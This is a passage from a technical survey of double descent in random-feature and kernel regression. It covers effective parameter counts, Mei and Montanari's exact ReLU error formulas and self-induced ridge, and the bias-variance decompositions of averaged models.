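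Part of the fall in the norm is trivial, because spreading the same function over twice as many similar features halves the sum of squared weights without changing the predictions. Multiplying the norm by √N corrects for this. The square of the scaled norm is yᵀK̂⁻¹y, where K̂ is the random kernel matrix on the training inputs, and it also falls on average as N grows. The kernel matrix for N features is the average of the N matrices obtained by leaving out one feature at a time. Since yᵀK⁻¹y is a convex function of K, its value at the average matrix is no larger than the average of its values at those N matrices.

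In a one-dimensional example of this effect, two random ReLU feature models, one with 40 features and one with 4,000, were fitted to ten points. Both curves passed through every point, but the wider model's curve was visibly smoother. Its scaled norm was about 159, compared with about 695 for the narrower model.

For noiseless labels, they support the argument with a theorem. Suppose that the inputs are spread uniformly over a d-dimensional cube and that the target f\* has a finite norm in the kernel's function space. With high probability, any function f in that space that fits all n labels satisfies

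max |f(x) − f\*(x)| < A·exp(−B(n/log n)^(1/d))·(‖f\*‖ + ‖f‖),

where A and B are constants. The difference f − f\* is zero at every training input, and a smooth function cannot move far from zero between closely spaced zeros. The kernel machine has the smallest ‖f‖ and therefore the smallest bound. In 784 dimensions, however, the bound barely improves with more data: (n/log n)^(1/d) is 1.009 for 10,000 examples and 1.010 for 20,000. The theorem gives a reason to prefer small norms, but it doesn't explain the accuracy on digits.

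A later analysis relates the norm to the test error directly. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Re-examining Double Descent and Scaling Laws under Norm-based Capacity via Deterministic Equivalence*, show that for large n and N > n, the squared scaled norm is close to

C·N/(N − n),

where C is its value in the kernel limit. The test error is a linear function of this quantity, so its excess over the kernel limit is proportional to n/(N − n). The excess at N = 1.1n is ten times the excess at 2n and 90 times the excess at 10n. It is positive at every finite width, which agrees with the kernel machine's lead on MNIST. The formula does not fit the ten-point example, where it predicts a fall in the norm by a factor of only 1.15 instead of 4.4. Ten points and a single draw of 40 features are too few for a large-sample result.

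The norm alone does not determine the test error. In simulations with random features, Wang and colleagues found that when two models had the same norm but were on opposite sides of the threshold, the wider one had the lower error. Their formula for the Gaussian linear model of the previous section gives the wider model the higher error. With a noise variance of 0.25 and a squared norm of 3.25, the error is 2.25 below the threshold and 2.44 above it.

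### Two ways of adding parameters

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, repeated the MNIST experiment with cosine features and obtained the same curve. But they argue that the number of features measures different things on either side of the threshold, and that the second descent appears only because the plot puts both on one horizontal axis.

The argument starts from another way to compute the minimum-norm interpolator. When N > n, the n training feature vectors span only n dimensions of the N-dimensional feature space. Their principal components, which can be found without the labels, form a basis for this span. One can describe each input by its n coordinates along these components and fit the labels by ordinary least squares, with n equations and n unknowns. This gives exactly the minimum-norm predictions, because the minimum-norm weights are a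 combination of the training feature vectors and so lie in the same span.

The number of coefficients fitted to the labels therefore stops growing at n, and further features only change the components. Curth and colleagues split the width into P, the number of components used in the regression, and E, the number of excess features. As the width increases, E stays at zero until P reaches n at the threshold, after which only E grows. The test error followed a U-shape when they increased P with E fixed, but fell and levelled off when they increased E with P fixed. The switch is easier to see in the earlier paper's experiments with decision trees, which added leaves to a single tree until it could grow no further and then averaged more and more trees.

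Curth and colleagues also stopped increasing P at some value below n and added excess features from there, which made the peak move or disappear. When they alternated between increasing P and adding excess features, they produced several peaks. Some of these models never fitted the training data exactly, so Curth and colleagues conclude that the interpolation threshold itself does not cause the second descent.

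This conclusion holds for the wider family of methods they consider, but moving the peak requires a different fitting procedure. Using fewer than n components regularises the fit by discarding the directions with the smallest singular values, which amplify noise the most. Minimum-norm regression always keeps all n components, so its peak stays at N = n.

### Counting effective parameters

Curth and colleagues propose replacing N with a count of effective parameters. The prediction at any input x is a weighted sum of the training labels, f(x) = Σⱼ sⱼ(x)yⱼ, and the weights sⱼ(x) do not depend on the labels. For a set of m inputs, the effective number of parameters is

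p = (n/m) Σ ‖s(x)‖², with the sum over the m inputs.

A method that averages the labels of the k nearest training examples gives each a weight of 1/k, so p is n/k. For least squares with N < n, p measured on the training inputs equals N. Beyond the threshold, the prediction at each training input is its own label, so p on the training inputs stays at n, but p on test inputs falls as the width grows. Curth and colleagues plotted the test error for one of the ten outputs (zero versus all other digits) against p on test inputs. The points beyond the threshold moved back toward smaller p, and the curve became U-shaped.

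The choice of test inputs matters because double descent does not occur on the training inputs. *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well* (2024) points out that every exact fit has an expected error of 2τ² on fresh labels for the training inputs. Half comes from the noise in the original labels, which the model fitted, and half from the noise in the new ones. Much of classical statistics concerned this kind of error, which may be one reason the second descent attracted little attention.

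Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) propose another count in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*. They define a model's degrees of freedom as the number of parameters that would give an ordinary least-squares regression the same gap between test and training error. Their measure applies to any prediction method and can include bias, whereas the count of Curth and colleagues applies only to predictions that are weighted sums of labels and measures only variance. In a linear regression with 100 examples and up to 300 features, the version of Patil and colleagues' measure based on fitting pure noise also fell as features were added beyond the interpolation threshold.

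The table shows how much the choice of count matters in the Gaussian linear model. It gives both counts as multiples of n, with the test error for τ² = 0.25. The last count is the pure-noise version.

| d/n | Count on training inputs | Count on test inputs (Curth and colleagues) | Degrees of freedom (Patil and colleagues) | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 9.0 | 0.90 | 2.25 |
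| 1.1 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 0.91 | 2.59 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.93 |

The models at d/n = 0.5 and d/n = 2 have the same effective count on test inputs, but their errors are 0.25 and 0.75. The count doesn't measure the signal that the larger model fails to capture. The error plotted against the effective count follows a straight line below the threshold and a separate U-shaped curve above it. Curth and colleagues found something similar on MNIST, where adding excess features lowered the whole curve and shifted it left.

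The folding also follows partly from how the count is defined. Label noise adds variance τ²‖s(x)‖² to a prediction, so the count on test inputs equals the noise part of the test error multiplied by n/τ². A model with a large noise error therefore lies far to the right on this axis, and the peak becomes the right-hand end of the curve.

Papers also disagree about a third count, effective dimensionality, which measures how many parameter directions the training data determine. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* reports that it rises up to the threshold and falls beyond it, as the test error does. Curth and colleagues had argued that a count of this type does not fall beyond the threshold in linear regression.

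The objection changes how one should read the plot, but not the error at each N. Beyond N = n, a larger width does not mean that the model reacts more strongly to noise, so the second descent does not contradict the classical trade-off between underfitting and overfitting. Someone who fits random features without a penalty should still avoid widths near n, and on data like MNIST can expect much larger widths to do better. Curth and colleagues agree that adding excess features generally helps, or at least does no harm.

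### The exact error on real images

For Fourier features, theory can predict the error curve from the images themselves. In *A random matrix analysis of random Fourier features* (2020), Liao, Couillet and Mahoney used both the cosine and the sine of each random projection, so M random directions give N = 2M real features. They plot the error against M, so the peak appears at M = n/2, where N = n.

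They first show why the Gaussian kernel matrix approximates the random kernel matrix poorly when N and n are comparable. Each entry of the random matrix is close to the corresponding Gaussian entry, but n² small errors can add up to a large change in the matrix as a whole. For example, when N < n, the random matrix has rank at most N, whereas the Gaussian matrix has rank n for distinct inputs.

The correction splits the Gaussian kernel into the average product of the cosines, K_c, and the average product of the sines, K_s. With λ multiplying the sum of squared weights and the training error averaged over examples, ridge regression depends on the inverse of a random n-by-n matrix. For large n, d and N, the average of this inverse is close to

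Q = [(M/n)(K_c/(1 + δ_c) + K_s/(1 + δ_s)) + λI]⁻¹,

where δ_c = tr(K_cQ)/n and δ_s = tr(K_sQ)/n. One solves these equations together for the two numbers δ_c and δ_s. If they are both close to some δ, the average prediction is that of Gaussian-kernel ridge regression with the penalty multiplied by 1 + δ. This is the same kind of enlarged ridge that Jacot and colleagues derived for Gaussian features.

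As λ approaches zero, δ stays bounded if N > n, so the enlarged penalty vanishes along with λ. If N < n, δ grows like 1/λ, so a substantial penalty remains even when the explicit one is negligible. The test error also depends on fluctuations around the average, which grow without bound at the threshold N = n as λ shrinks.

Liao and colleagues tested the formulas on MNIST images of the digits 3 and 7. With 1,000 training images, the predicted training errors matched the measured ones almost perfectly, while the Gaussian-kernel prediction was far off, especially at small widths. With 500 training images, the test error peaked at N = n for λ = 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻³, but fell smoothly with width for λ = 1 and 10. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests that regularisation may also explain why researchers generally don't see the peak as they increase the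 size of language models.

The training-error formula treats the images and labels as given and averages only over the first layer. The test-error formula requires a fairly weak assumption about the inputs, which covers Gaussian vectors and any smooth enough transformation of them, including images from some generative networks.

Another experiment shows how far an input must be from the training data before the peak affects it. The experiment used N = n = 1,024 and tested the model on its own training images with added Gaussian noise. When the noise variance was below λ, the test error was about the same as the training error. Above λ, the test error grew in proportion to the variance.

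### Fourier series with a closed formula

Belkin, Hsu, Ma and Mandal also simulated a one-dimensional version of their model, with waves on a circle and 256 training points. The error peaked at N = 256 even without noise, and the widest model did better than any model with N below 256.

Xu, Shen and Zhao (2026), in *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models*, derive the exact error for a related model. The target is a sum of D waves, sampled at D equally spaced points on a circle. The coefficients are random, with equal variances that add up to 1, and the noise at all D points has total variance τ². The training set is a random selection of about n points, and the model uses a random selection of about N waves. Write r for n/D and q for N/D. As D grows, the squared error summed over all coefficients approaches

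1 − 2q + (1 + τ²)·q(1 − q)/(r − q) for q < r, and

1 − 2r + (1 + τ²)·r(1 − r)/(q − r) for q > r.

It is infinite at q = r. Belkin, Hsu and Xu had already proved the formula above the threshold without noise. Xu and colleagues extend it to below the threshold and add noise.

The factor 1 + τ² explains the peak in noiseless data. The waves missing from the model still contribute to the labels, and the fit has to represent their contribution using the waves in the model. The fit therefore amplifies their contribution in the same way as noise. MNIST labels contain few mistakes, so a similar effect may account for much of the peak there.

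With a quarter of the points observed and no noise, the error is 1.40 when the model uses a tenth of the waves, 1.25 when it uses half and 0.75 when it uses all of them. Predicting zero everywhere has an error of 1, so only very wide models are worth fitting. Xu and colleagues conclude that wide models do better at low noise and that narrow ones may do better at high noise. In the formulas, the dividing line is τ² = 1. Using all D waves gives an error of 1 − (1 − τ²)r, which is lower than that of any model below the threshold when τ² is less than 1. When τ² is greater than 1, predicting zero is better than every fitted model.

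At r = 1/4 the curve has no first descent, because all the waves are equally important and a few of them capture too little of the target. Xu and colleagues obtained the full double descent in a simulation where the coefficients declined as 1/j² and the model added the most important waves first.

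## ReLU features on a high-dimensional sphere

Mei and Montanari (preprint 2019, journal version 2022) calculated the limiting test error of ridge regression on nonlinear random features, including ReLU features, for a noisy target in high dimensions. Hastie and colleagues had already found the error due to label noise in the ridgeless limit, and Mei and Montanari added the error due to the target itself. In their model, the error peaks at the interpolation threshold even without label noise, and it is lowest when the width is far larger than the number of examples. The Gaussian linear model has neither property unless it omits some relevant inputs.

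### The model

Each input x is a random point on a sphere of radius √d in d dimensions, so its coordinates have variance 1. Each first-layer vector wᵢ is a random point on the sphere of radius 1, which makes wᵢ·x close to a standard Gaussian number. The labels are

y = β₀ + β·x + h(x) + ε,

where β·x is the linear part of the target, h is a nonlinear part and ε is noise with variance τ². The linear part has power ‖β‖², meaning its variance over random inputs, and the nonlinear part has power ν². The signal-to-noise ratio counts only the linear part as signal:

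ρ = ‖β‖²/(ν² + τ²).

Mei and Montanari take h to be a random function with no constant or linear component, such as a quadratic function of x with random Gaussian coefficients. Unlike the noise, h is the same function for every example, so in principle a model could learn it.

The output weights minimise (1/n)‖y − Φa‖² + (Nλ/d)‖a‖². The theory covers the proportional regime, in which N, n and d grow while N/d and n/d stay fixed. In this limit, the test error of a single random draw of data, noise and first layer approaches a fixed number, so there is no need to average over repeated experiments.

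### Replacing a feature with a line plus noise

The activation function affects the result through three numbers. With G a standard Gaussian variable, they are

μ₀ = E[σ(G)], μ₁ = E[Gσ(G)] and μ\*² = E[σ(G)²] − μ₀² − μ₁².

The line μ₀ + μ₁u is the best straight-line approximation to σ(u) for Gaussian u, and μ\*² is the variance the line leaves unexplained. For the ReLU, μ₀ = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.40 and μ₁ = 1/2. Since E[σ(G)²] = 1/2, μ\*² = 1/2 − 1/(2π) − 1/4 ≈ 0.091. The ratio ζ = μ₁/μ\* measures how linear the activation is, and for the ReLU ζ² = 0.25/0.091 ≈ 2.75.

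Every feature then has the form

σ(w·x) = μ₀ + μ₁ w·x + μ\* z,

where z has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with w·x. It is not independent of w·x, because both are functions of the same input. Mei and Montanari show that one can nevertheless replace z with a fresh Gaussian number, drawn independently for every feature and every example, without changing the limiting test error. This is a case of Gaussian equivalence.

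The heuristic reason is the size of the correlations between features. Two random first-layer vectors have an inner product of order 1/√d. The linear parts of their features have correlations of that size, while the leftover parts have correlations of order 1/d. When N is proportional to d, an N by N random matrix with entries of size 1/√d has eigenvalues of order 1, so the correlations between linear parts affect the fit however large d is. With entries of size 1/d, the eigenvalues shrink like 1/√d, so the effect of the correlations between leftover parts disappears as d grows. In simulations with 300 examples in 100 dimensions, the errors from the Gaussian substitutes agreed closely with the predicted curve for ReLU features.

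### Why the model learns only the linear part

After the replacement, each feature is a linear function of w·x plus noise. Any weighted sum of features is then a linear function of x plus noise, so no choice of output weights can reproduce a term such as x₁x₂. There are also too few examples to learn a general quadratic function of d variables, which has about d²/2 coefficients, because the number of examples is only proportional to d.

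The nonlinear part h therefore affects the test error in two ways. The model misses all of it, which adds ν². It also disturbs the fit of the linear part, because h(x) varies across the training examples in a way that the model can't distinguish from noise. The limiting test error is

‖β‖²·B + (τ² + ν²)·V + ν²,

where B and V are the bias and variance for a linear target of power 1 and noise of variance 1. Mei and Montanari define both by redrawing only the label noise. (Separating the effects of the data and the first layer requires a finer split, which matters when one averages several networks.)

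They tested this with three targets: x₁ with noise of variance 0.5, and two noiseless ones, x₁ + (x₁² − 1)/2 and x₁ + x₁x₂/√2. In each case the linear part has power 1 and the rest has power 0.5. The formula gives the same error for all three when error is measured against the labels, and the simulated errors were very close. The two nonlinear targets are fixed functions, whereas the theorem requires h to be random, so the result probably holds beyond the cases the theorem covers.

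Making the model wider does not help it learn h when the number of examples is proportional to d. The error stays at or above ν² even as N/d goes to infinity. To learn quadratic terms, the numbers of examples and features must both grow like d². With d fixed, by contrast, a ReLU model of unlimited width can fit nonlinear functions, given enough data.

### How the proof works

The test error has an explicit formula in terms of the ridge solution, but the formula contains the inverse of a large random matrix. The proof derives the formula's limit in four steps.

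1. Because the inputs have no preferred direction, the error is the same for every β of a given length. One can therefore average over random β, and over h and the noise. This reduces the error to three traces of matrix products. Each contains the inverse matrix, and two also contain the covariance matrix of the features, which the proof replaces with μ₁²WWᵀ + μ\*²I plus a constant term, where the rows of W are the first-layer vectors.
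2. All three traces are derivatives of one quantity, the logarithm of the determinant of a larger matrix. This matrix has N + n rows and contains the features, the products of the first-layer vectors and the products of the inputs. Five adjustable coefficients multiply its parts. Differentiating with respect to them and then setting them to zero gives the traces.
3. Removing one row and the matching column changes the large matrix very little. Comparing the matrix with and without them gives two equations for two unknown numbers, which describe the average diagonal entries of its inverse.
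4. Integrating the solution recovers the logarithm of the determinant, and differentiating it gives B and V.

The result depends on ζ, N/d, n/d and λ/μ\*². These determine a number χ through the two equations of step 3. B and V are ratios of polynomials in χ with the same denominator. In the ridgeless limit, this denominator is zero at N = n but the numerators are not, so bias and variance both diverge there.

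### A shorter formula without a penalty

In the ridgeless limit the polynomials reduce to something one can evaluate by hand. Define m(s) as the number between 0 and 1 that solves

s = (1 − m)(1 + 1/(ζ²m)).

It falls from 1 towards 0 as s increases.

Below the threshold, the Gaussian replacement gives the answer directly. With unlimited data, the best combination of N features would still miss a share m(N/d) of the linear part's power. In the Gaussian model this missing part is independent of the features, so it acts as extra label noise. Least squares with N inputs turns label noise of variance v into a test error of v·N/(n − N), as in plain linear regression. Adding the missing part itself gives

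B = m(N/d)·n/(n − N) and V = N/(n − N).

This explains why the error peaks even when the labels have no noise. Near N = n, the fit greatly amplifies the part of the target function that the features cannot represent, as in the Fourier series model.

Above the threshold, *The φ Curve* (2025) writes the error of random-feature models as the wide-limit value plus a term proportional to 1/(N − n). For Mei and Montanari's model, with m = m(n/d) and q = (1 − m)²d/n, this becomes

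B = m²/(1 − q) + m·n/(N − n) and V = q/(1 − q) + n/(N − n).

The width appears only in the last term of each expression, so both bias and variance fall steadily beyond the threshold, as Mei and Montanari prove from the polynomials. In the Gaussian linear model, however, the bias rises beyond the threshold.

For n/d = 3 and a linear target of power 1, the ReLU has m(3) = 0.145 and q = 0.244, so the noiseless error in the wide limit is 0.021/0.756 = 0.028. This error is 0.145 higher at width 2n and 1.45 higher at width 1.1n. The table also gives the noiseless error with the best ridge penalty at each width, calculated from the full formula, and the unpenalised error for noise of variance 0.25.

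| N/n | Noiseless error (B) | Noiseless error, best penalty | Variance (V) | Error with τ² = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 1.63 | 0.28 | 9.00 | 3.88 |
| 1.1 | 1.48 | 0.24 | 10.3 | 4.06 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 1.32 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.044 | 0.044 | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| Wide limit | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.32 | 0.11 |

Without noise or a penalty, the lowest error below the threshold is 0.62, at about N = n/2. Every width above about 1.25n gives a lower error. Every ReLU feature depends on all d coordinates, so, unlike in the Fourier series model, this happens without omitting relevant inputs.

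The best penalty removes the peak. At N = n, where the unpenalised error is infinite, it brings the noiseless error down to 0.26, and the error then falls at every step in the table. Mei and Montanari also find, in plots for noisy labels with n/d = 10, that the test error decreases throughout when the penalty is tuned separately at each width. They observe this by evaluating the formula and do not prove it for all parameter values. They also note that, with a small fixed penalty, the scaled norm of the weights, N‖a‖²/d, rises up to the threshold and falls beyond it, as on the handwritten digits.

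Adding data can make the unpenalised model worse. With N/d fixed at 3, raising n from 0.5N to 0.9N increases the noiseless error from 0.45 to 1.50, because n approaches the interpolation threshold n = N from below. At n = 2N the error falls to 0.29.

### Does the formula describe the minimum-norm interpolator?

The ridgeless values above come from letting N, n and d grow with a fixed positive λ, then taking λ to zero. For the minimum-norm interpolator, λ goes to zero first, so its error need not approach the value in the table as the model grows. The two could differ if the random kernel matrix had eigenvalues that approached zero as the dimension increased.

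Mei and Montanari conjecture that the order makes no difference. Their simulations support this, since the measured errors agree very well with the formula at λ = 10⁻⁸ for several values of d. They still leave the proof to future work in the journal version.

The formula for exact interpolation appears to remain a conjecture, although the simulations are reassuring for practical purposes. Yang, Bai and Mei (2021), in *Exact Gap between Generalization Error and Uniform Convergence in Random Feature Models*, apply the formula to the minimum-norm interpolator, but they cite the original theorem, which requires a positive λ. *Conditioning of Random Feature Matrices* (2021) treats the minimum-norm interpolator directly but proves an upper bound on its error, not the exact limit.

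### The ridge built into the kernel

In the wide limit, the model fits the training labels almost exactly and still predicts well. The reason is visible in the ReLU kernel, which on this sphere depends only on t = x·x′/d, the cosine of the angle between x and x′. Two different random inputs are nearly perpendicular, with t of order 1/√d. For such small t, the kernel is close to the straight line 1/(2π) + t/4, which is μ₀² + μ₁²t. An input compared with itself has t = 1, where the kernel equals 0.5 but the line gives only 0.159 + 0.25 = 0.409. The difference, 0.091, is μ\*². The kernel matrix on the training inputs is therefore close to

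μ₀²·11ᵀ + μ₁²·XXᵀ/d + μ\*²·I,

where 1 is a vector of ones and X contains one input per row.

The constant term mainly lets the model fit the mean of the labels. Leaving it out, and dividing the other terms by μ₁²/d, gives the prediction

f(x) = xᵀXᵀ(XXᵀ + (d/ζ²)·I)⁻¹y.

This is ordinary linear ridge regression on the d input coordinates, with a penalty of d/ζ². For the ReLU the penalty is about 0.36d, even without an explicit penalty. Mei and Montanari call this "self-induced" regularisation. The nonlinear parts of the features absorb the noise, as the weak coordinates did in the earlier example of benign overfitting. They contribute to the kernel only when it compares an input with itself, so they can correct the prediction at each training point while barely changing it elsewhere.

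Other activation functions have different built-in penalties. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) gives μ₁ and μ\* for several of them. The error function, a smooth S-shaped curve, is nearly linear over the relevant range and has a penalty of 0.09d. The sign function, which outputs only plus or minus 1, has a penalty of 0.57d.

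The built-in ridge also causes all of the wide model's error in the table's noiseless case. With three times as many examples as dimensions and no noise, plain least squares on the raw inputs would recover β exactly, but the ReLU model shrinks the weights unnecessarily and has an error of 0.028. When the noise variance is 0.25, the same shrinkage helps, and the wide model's error is 0.108, compared with 0.125 for plain least squares.

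### When no penalty is best

For linear ridge regression with this kind of input, the best total penalty is d/ρ. The wide random-feature model already has a built-in ridge of d/ζ², so when ρ is less than ζ², the best penalty to add is the difference between the two. When ρ is greater than ζ², the built-in ridge is already too strong and any added penalty increases the error, so the best choice is λ = 0.

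The critical signal-to-noise ratio is therefore ζ², or about 2.75 for the ReLU, whatever the value of n/d. Mei and Montanari give it in a less transparent form,

ρ\* = (ω² − ω)/((1 − n/d)ω + n/d),

where ω is the negative solution of ω² + (ζ²n/d − ζ² − 1)ω − ζ²n/d = 0. Rearranging the quadratic gives ω² − ω = ζ²((1 − n/d)ω + n/d). The numerator is thus ζ² times the denominator, and ρ\* = ζ².

Displays 40 and 41 of the preprint, which state this result formally, have the two inequalities reversed. They assign zero penalty to low signal-to-noise ratios and a positive penalty to high ones. The paper's text, its figures and the argument in its proof agree with the direction given here.

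The next table covers the wide limit with n/d = 3, for ReLU features and a linear target of power 1.

| Signal-to-noise ratio ρ | Best total ridge | Error with no added penalty | Error with best added penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5d | 1.64 | 0.65 |
| 1 | d | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 2.75 | 0.36d | 0.145 | 0.145 |
| 4 | 0.25d | 0.108 | 0.108 |

At ρ = 4 the built-in ridge gives an error only slightly above the 0.106 that a total ridge of exactly 0.25d would give. Reaching that total would require a negative added penalty. At ρ = 0.2 the unpenalised model does worse than predicting zero. Fitting noisy labels exactly is therefore the best option when the signal is strong but a poor one when it is weak, even with the same model and number of examples.

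The critical ratio applies only in the wide limit. At N = 2n in the noiseless example, where ρ is infinite, the best penalty is still positive and lowers the error from 0.17 to 0.14. A model of moderate width also has error from its random first layer, and a penalty reduces that error too.

The rule also concerns the best penalty for a given activation function, and changing the activation can have the same effect as changing the penalty. Mei and Montanari show that, in the wide limit, all activations whose ζ² is at least ρ have the same lowest achievable error, because a suitable added penalty brings each of them to the same total ridge. Activations with a smaller ζ² have too much built-in ridge to reach that error.

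### What bounds based on the norm miss

Because the formula is exact, it can be used to test more general theories of prediction error. A common approach, uniform convergence, bounds the largest gap between test and training error over a class of models, and therefore the gap for whichever model in the class training selects. Yang and colleagues calculated such bounds for random features with a linear target, using the class of all weight vectors whose norm is at most slightly above that of the minimum-norm interpolator. They also calculated the bound for only those weight vectors in the class that fit the training data exactly.

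The table shows how these quantities change with n/d in the wide limit. Yang and colleagues estimated the rates from their formulas numerically. With noise, the last two rows exclude the unavoidable error τ².

| Quantity | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Bound over all weights in the class | falls like (n/d)^(−1/2) | grows like (n/d)^(1/2) |
| Bound over exact fits in the class | falls like (n/d)^(−1) | stays roughly constant |
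| Minimum-norm interpolator | falls like (n/d)^(−2) | falls like (n/d)^(−1) |

With noisy labels, the ordinary bound becomes less informative with more data, even though the predictions improve. The squared norm needed for an exact fit grows in proportion to n/d, and a class large enough to contain that fit also contains very bad models. Restricting the class to exact fits removes most of the bad models, but the resulting bound still does not show that the excess error goes to zero.

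The last row agrees with the short formula. For large n/d, m(n/d) is close to d/(ζ²n), so the noiseless error is close to d²/(ζ⁴n²). The variance is close to d/n, the same as for least squares on the raw inputs. With plenty of data, the nonlinear features therefore predict a linear target almost as well as the raw inputs do, but no better.

### Learning a rule while memorising exceptions

Farné and colleagues use the same high-dimensional setting to ask when one model can both learn a rule and memorize exceptions to it, as a language learner does with regular and irregular verbs. Each training label is the sign of a fixed linear function of x, except for a randomly chosen fraction of labels that are coin flips. The model should predict the sign correctly on new inputs and also reproduce the coin flips on the training inputs, whereas classical statistics treats such label noise as something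 to ignore.

The sign is a nonlinear function, so part of the rule acts as noise. Only 2/π, or 64%, of its variance is linear in x, which gives a signal-to-noise ratio of 1.75 even when no labels are random. This is below the critical value of 2.75 for the ReLU, so a wide ReLU model trained with squared error predicts the rule better with a positive penalty than with none. Farné and colleagues find that the best penalty on the kernel is μ₁²/ρ − μ\*², or zero if that is negative, which is again the best ridge minus the built-in ridge. They used the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, so their result supports Mei and Montanari's by a different method.

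With the penalty, the model no longer fits every random label. The built-in ridge is exactly right only if ζ² = ρ. The unpenalised model then memorises all the exceptions and predicts the rule as well as any kernel can with squared error. If ζ² is larger than ρ, the model must give up some memorisation to reach the best prediction, and if ζ² is smaller, it memorises everything but predicts the rule less well.

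Farné and colleagues tested whether the same conflict arises in trained networks, using 6,144 CIFAR10 images. The rule was to tell cats from dogs, and the exceptions were 1,228 pictures of cars with random labels. They froze the features of several networks and refitted only the output weights with a range of ridge penalties. With random features from a two-layer convolutional network, the unpenalised fit memorised the car labels, but the fit that best predicted cats and dogs got many of those labels wrong. Training the two-layer network before freezing its features improved both prediction and memorisation, but some conflict remained. With features from a trained four-layer network, the fit that best separated cats from dogs still gave every car its assigned label.

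Ridge regression set the output weights in every case, so the improvement must come from the features. The experiment doesn't show whether the additional layers caused it or how training produced such features. It does suggest that the trade-off between a useful penalty and exact memorisation, unavoidable for most fixed activations in this model, arises partly because the first layer isn't trained.

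## Averaging several random-feature networks

Two random-feature models fitted to the same n examples give different predictions if their randomly drawn first layers differ. Averaging the predictions of K such models, with independently drawn first layers, reduces the part of the error that varies from one first layer to the next. Near the interpolation threshold, that part is almost the whole error, so the error of an average of many unpenalised models has no peak at N = n.

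### Splitting the variance by source

A prediction depends on three random draws: the first layer, the training inputs and the label noise. Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, split the variance symmetrically among the three. Their first-layer term is the variance that remains after averaging the prediction over inputs and noise, and their inputs term is the variance that remains after averaging it over first layers and noise. Averaging over the noise alone leaves more variance than the sum of these two terms, and the difference is the interaction between the first layer and the inputs.

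Three sources give seven terms. Two, the noise term and the interaction of noise with the first layer, vanish in the proportional regime. The table gives the rest for the ReLU example of the previous section, with n = 3d, a linear target of power 1, noise variance 0.25 and no penalty. The values come from Adlam and Pennington's formulas, with the constant part of the ReLU features removed.

| N/n | Bias | First layer | Inputs | First layer and inputs | Inputs and noise | All three | Total |
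|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.096 | 0.214 | 0.018 | 0.292 | 0.047 | 0.203 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 0.027 | 0.137 | 0.008 | 1.461 | 0.076 | 2.174 | 3.88 |
| 1.1 | 0.021 | 0.109 | 0.007 | 1.339 | 0.081 | 2.500 | 4.06 |
| 2 | 0.021 | 0.053 | 0.007 | 0.092 | 0.081 | 0.250 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.021 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.081 | 0.028 | 0.15 |

Only two interactions diverge at N = n, the one between the first layer and the inputs and the one among the first layer, the inputs and the label noise. The first does not involve label noise, so the peak appears even when the labels are noiseless. The second makes the peak higher when the labels are noisy.

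Near the threshold, the fit amplifies weak patterns in the training data, and the first layer affects which ones. Networks with different first layers therefore make large errors in mostly unrelated directions, and averaging the networks cancels these errors.

### Why papers disagree about what diverges

d'Ascoli, Refinetti and colleagues (2020), in *Double Trouble in Double Descent*, split the variance in sequence. They first redraw the noise with everything else fixed, and call the result noise variance. They then average over the noise and redraw the first layer, which gives the initialisation variance. What still varies with the inputs is the sampling variance. The noise and initialisation variances diverge at the threshold, while the bias and the sampling variance stay finite and are constant beyond it.

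The order matters because the interaction between the first layer and the inputs counts toward whichever is redrawn first. If d'Ascoli and colleagues had redrawn the inputs before the first layer, the same peak would have appeared as sampling variance. Rocks and Mehta (2022), in *Bias-variance decomposition of overparameterized regression with random linear features*, use the textbook definition, which redraws the training data and keeps the first layer fixed. The next table translates four conventions into Adlam and Pennington's terms.

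| Work | Terms counted as bias | What diverges at N = n |
|---|---|---|
| Mei and Montanari | Bias and every term without noise | Bias and variance |
| d'Ascoli and colleagues | Bias only | Noise and initialisation variance |
| Rocks and Mehta | Bias and first layer | Variance |
| Jacot and colleagues | Bias and every term without the first layer | Variance |

The total error is the same under every convention. d'Ascoli and colleagues used the non-rigorous replica method, but their predictions agreed closely with simulations with 200 input dimensions.

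### How much averaging helps

Averaging K models divides every error term that involves the first layer by K and leaves the others unchanged. At N = 1.1n, these terms make up 3.95 of the total error of 4.06. The error falls to 2.08 with two models and 0.50 with ten, and it approaches 0.11 as K grows. At N = 10n, these terms contribute only 0.04, so averaging can reduce the error by at most that amount.

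Averaging models fitted to independent training sets would also remove the peak, because both diverging terms involve the data as well as the first layer. However, this requires more data, whereas drawing another first layer requires only more computation.

### The effective ridge of a narrow model

Above the threshold, an unlimited average of unpenalised models has the same error as the kernel limit. Below it, the average behaves like kernel regression with a ridge, even though no model has a penalty. The equation of Jacot and colleagues for the effective ridge, μ̃ = μ + (μ̃/N) Σⱼ sⱼ/(μ̃ + sⱼ) with μ = λ/N, explains why. If all n kernel eigenvalues on the training set equal s, it becomes a quadratic equation with the solution

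μ̃ = ½[b + √(b² + 4μs)], where b = μ + (n/N − 1)s.

As μ shrinks to zero, the effective ridge μ̃ approaches (n/N − 1)s when N < n and zero when N ≥ n. With half as many features as examples, the effective ridge is therefore s, and kernel ridge regression fits s/(s + s) = 1/2 of each label.

One can check this result geometrically. When N < n, least squares projects the label vector onto the N-dimensional space spanned by the feature columns. With equal eigenvalues and Gaussian features, this space has a uniformly random orientation, so on average the projection keeps a share N/n of the label vector, which equals s/(μ̃ + s).

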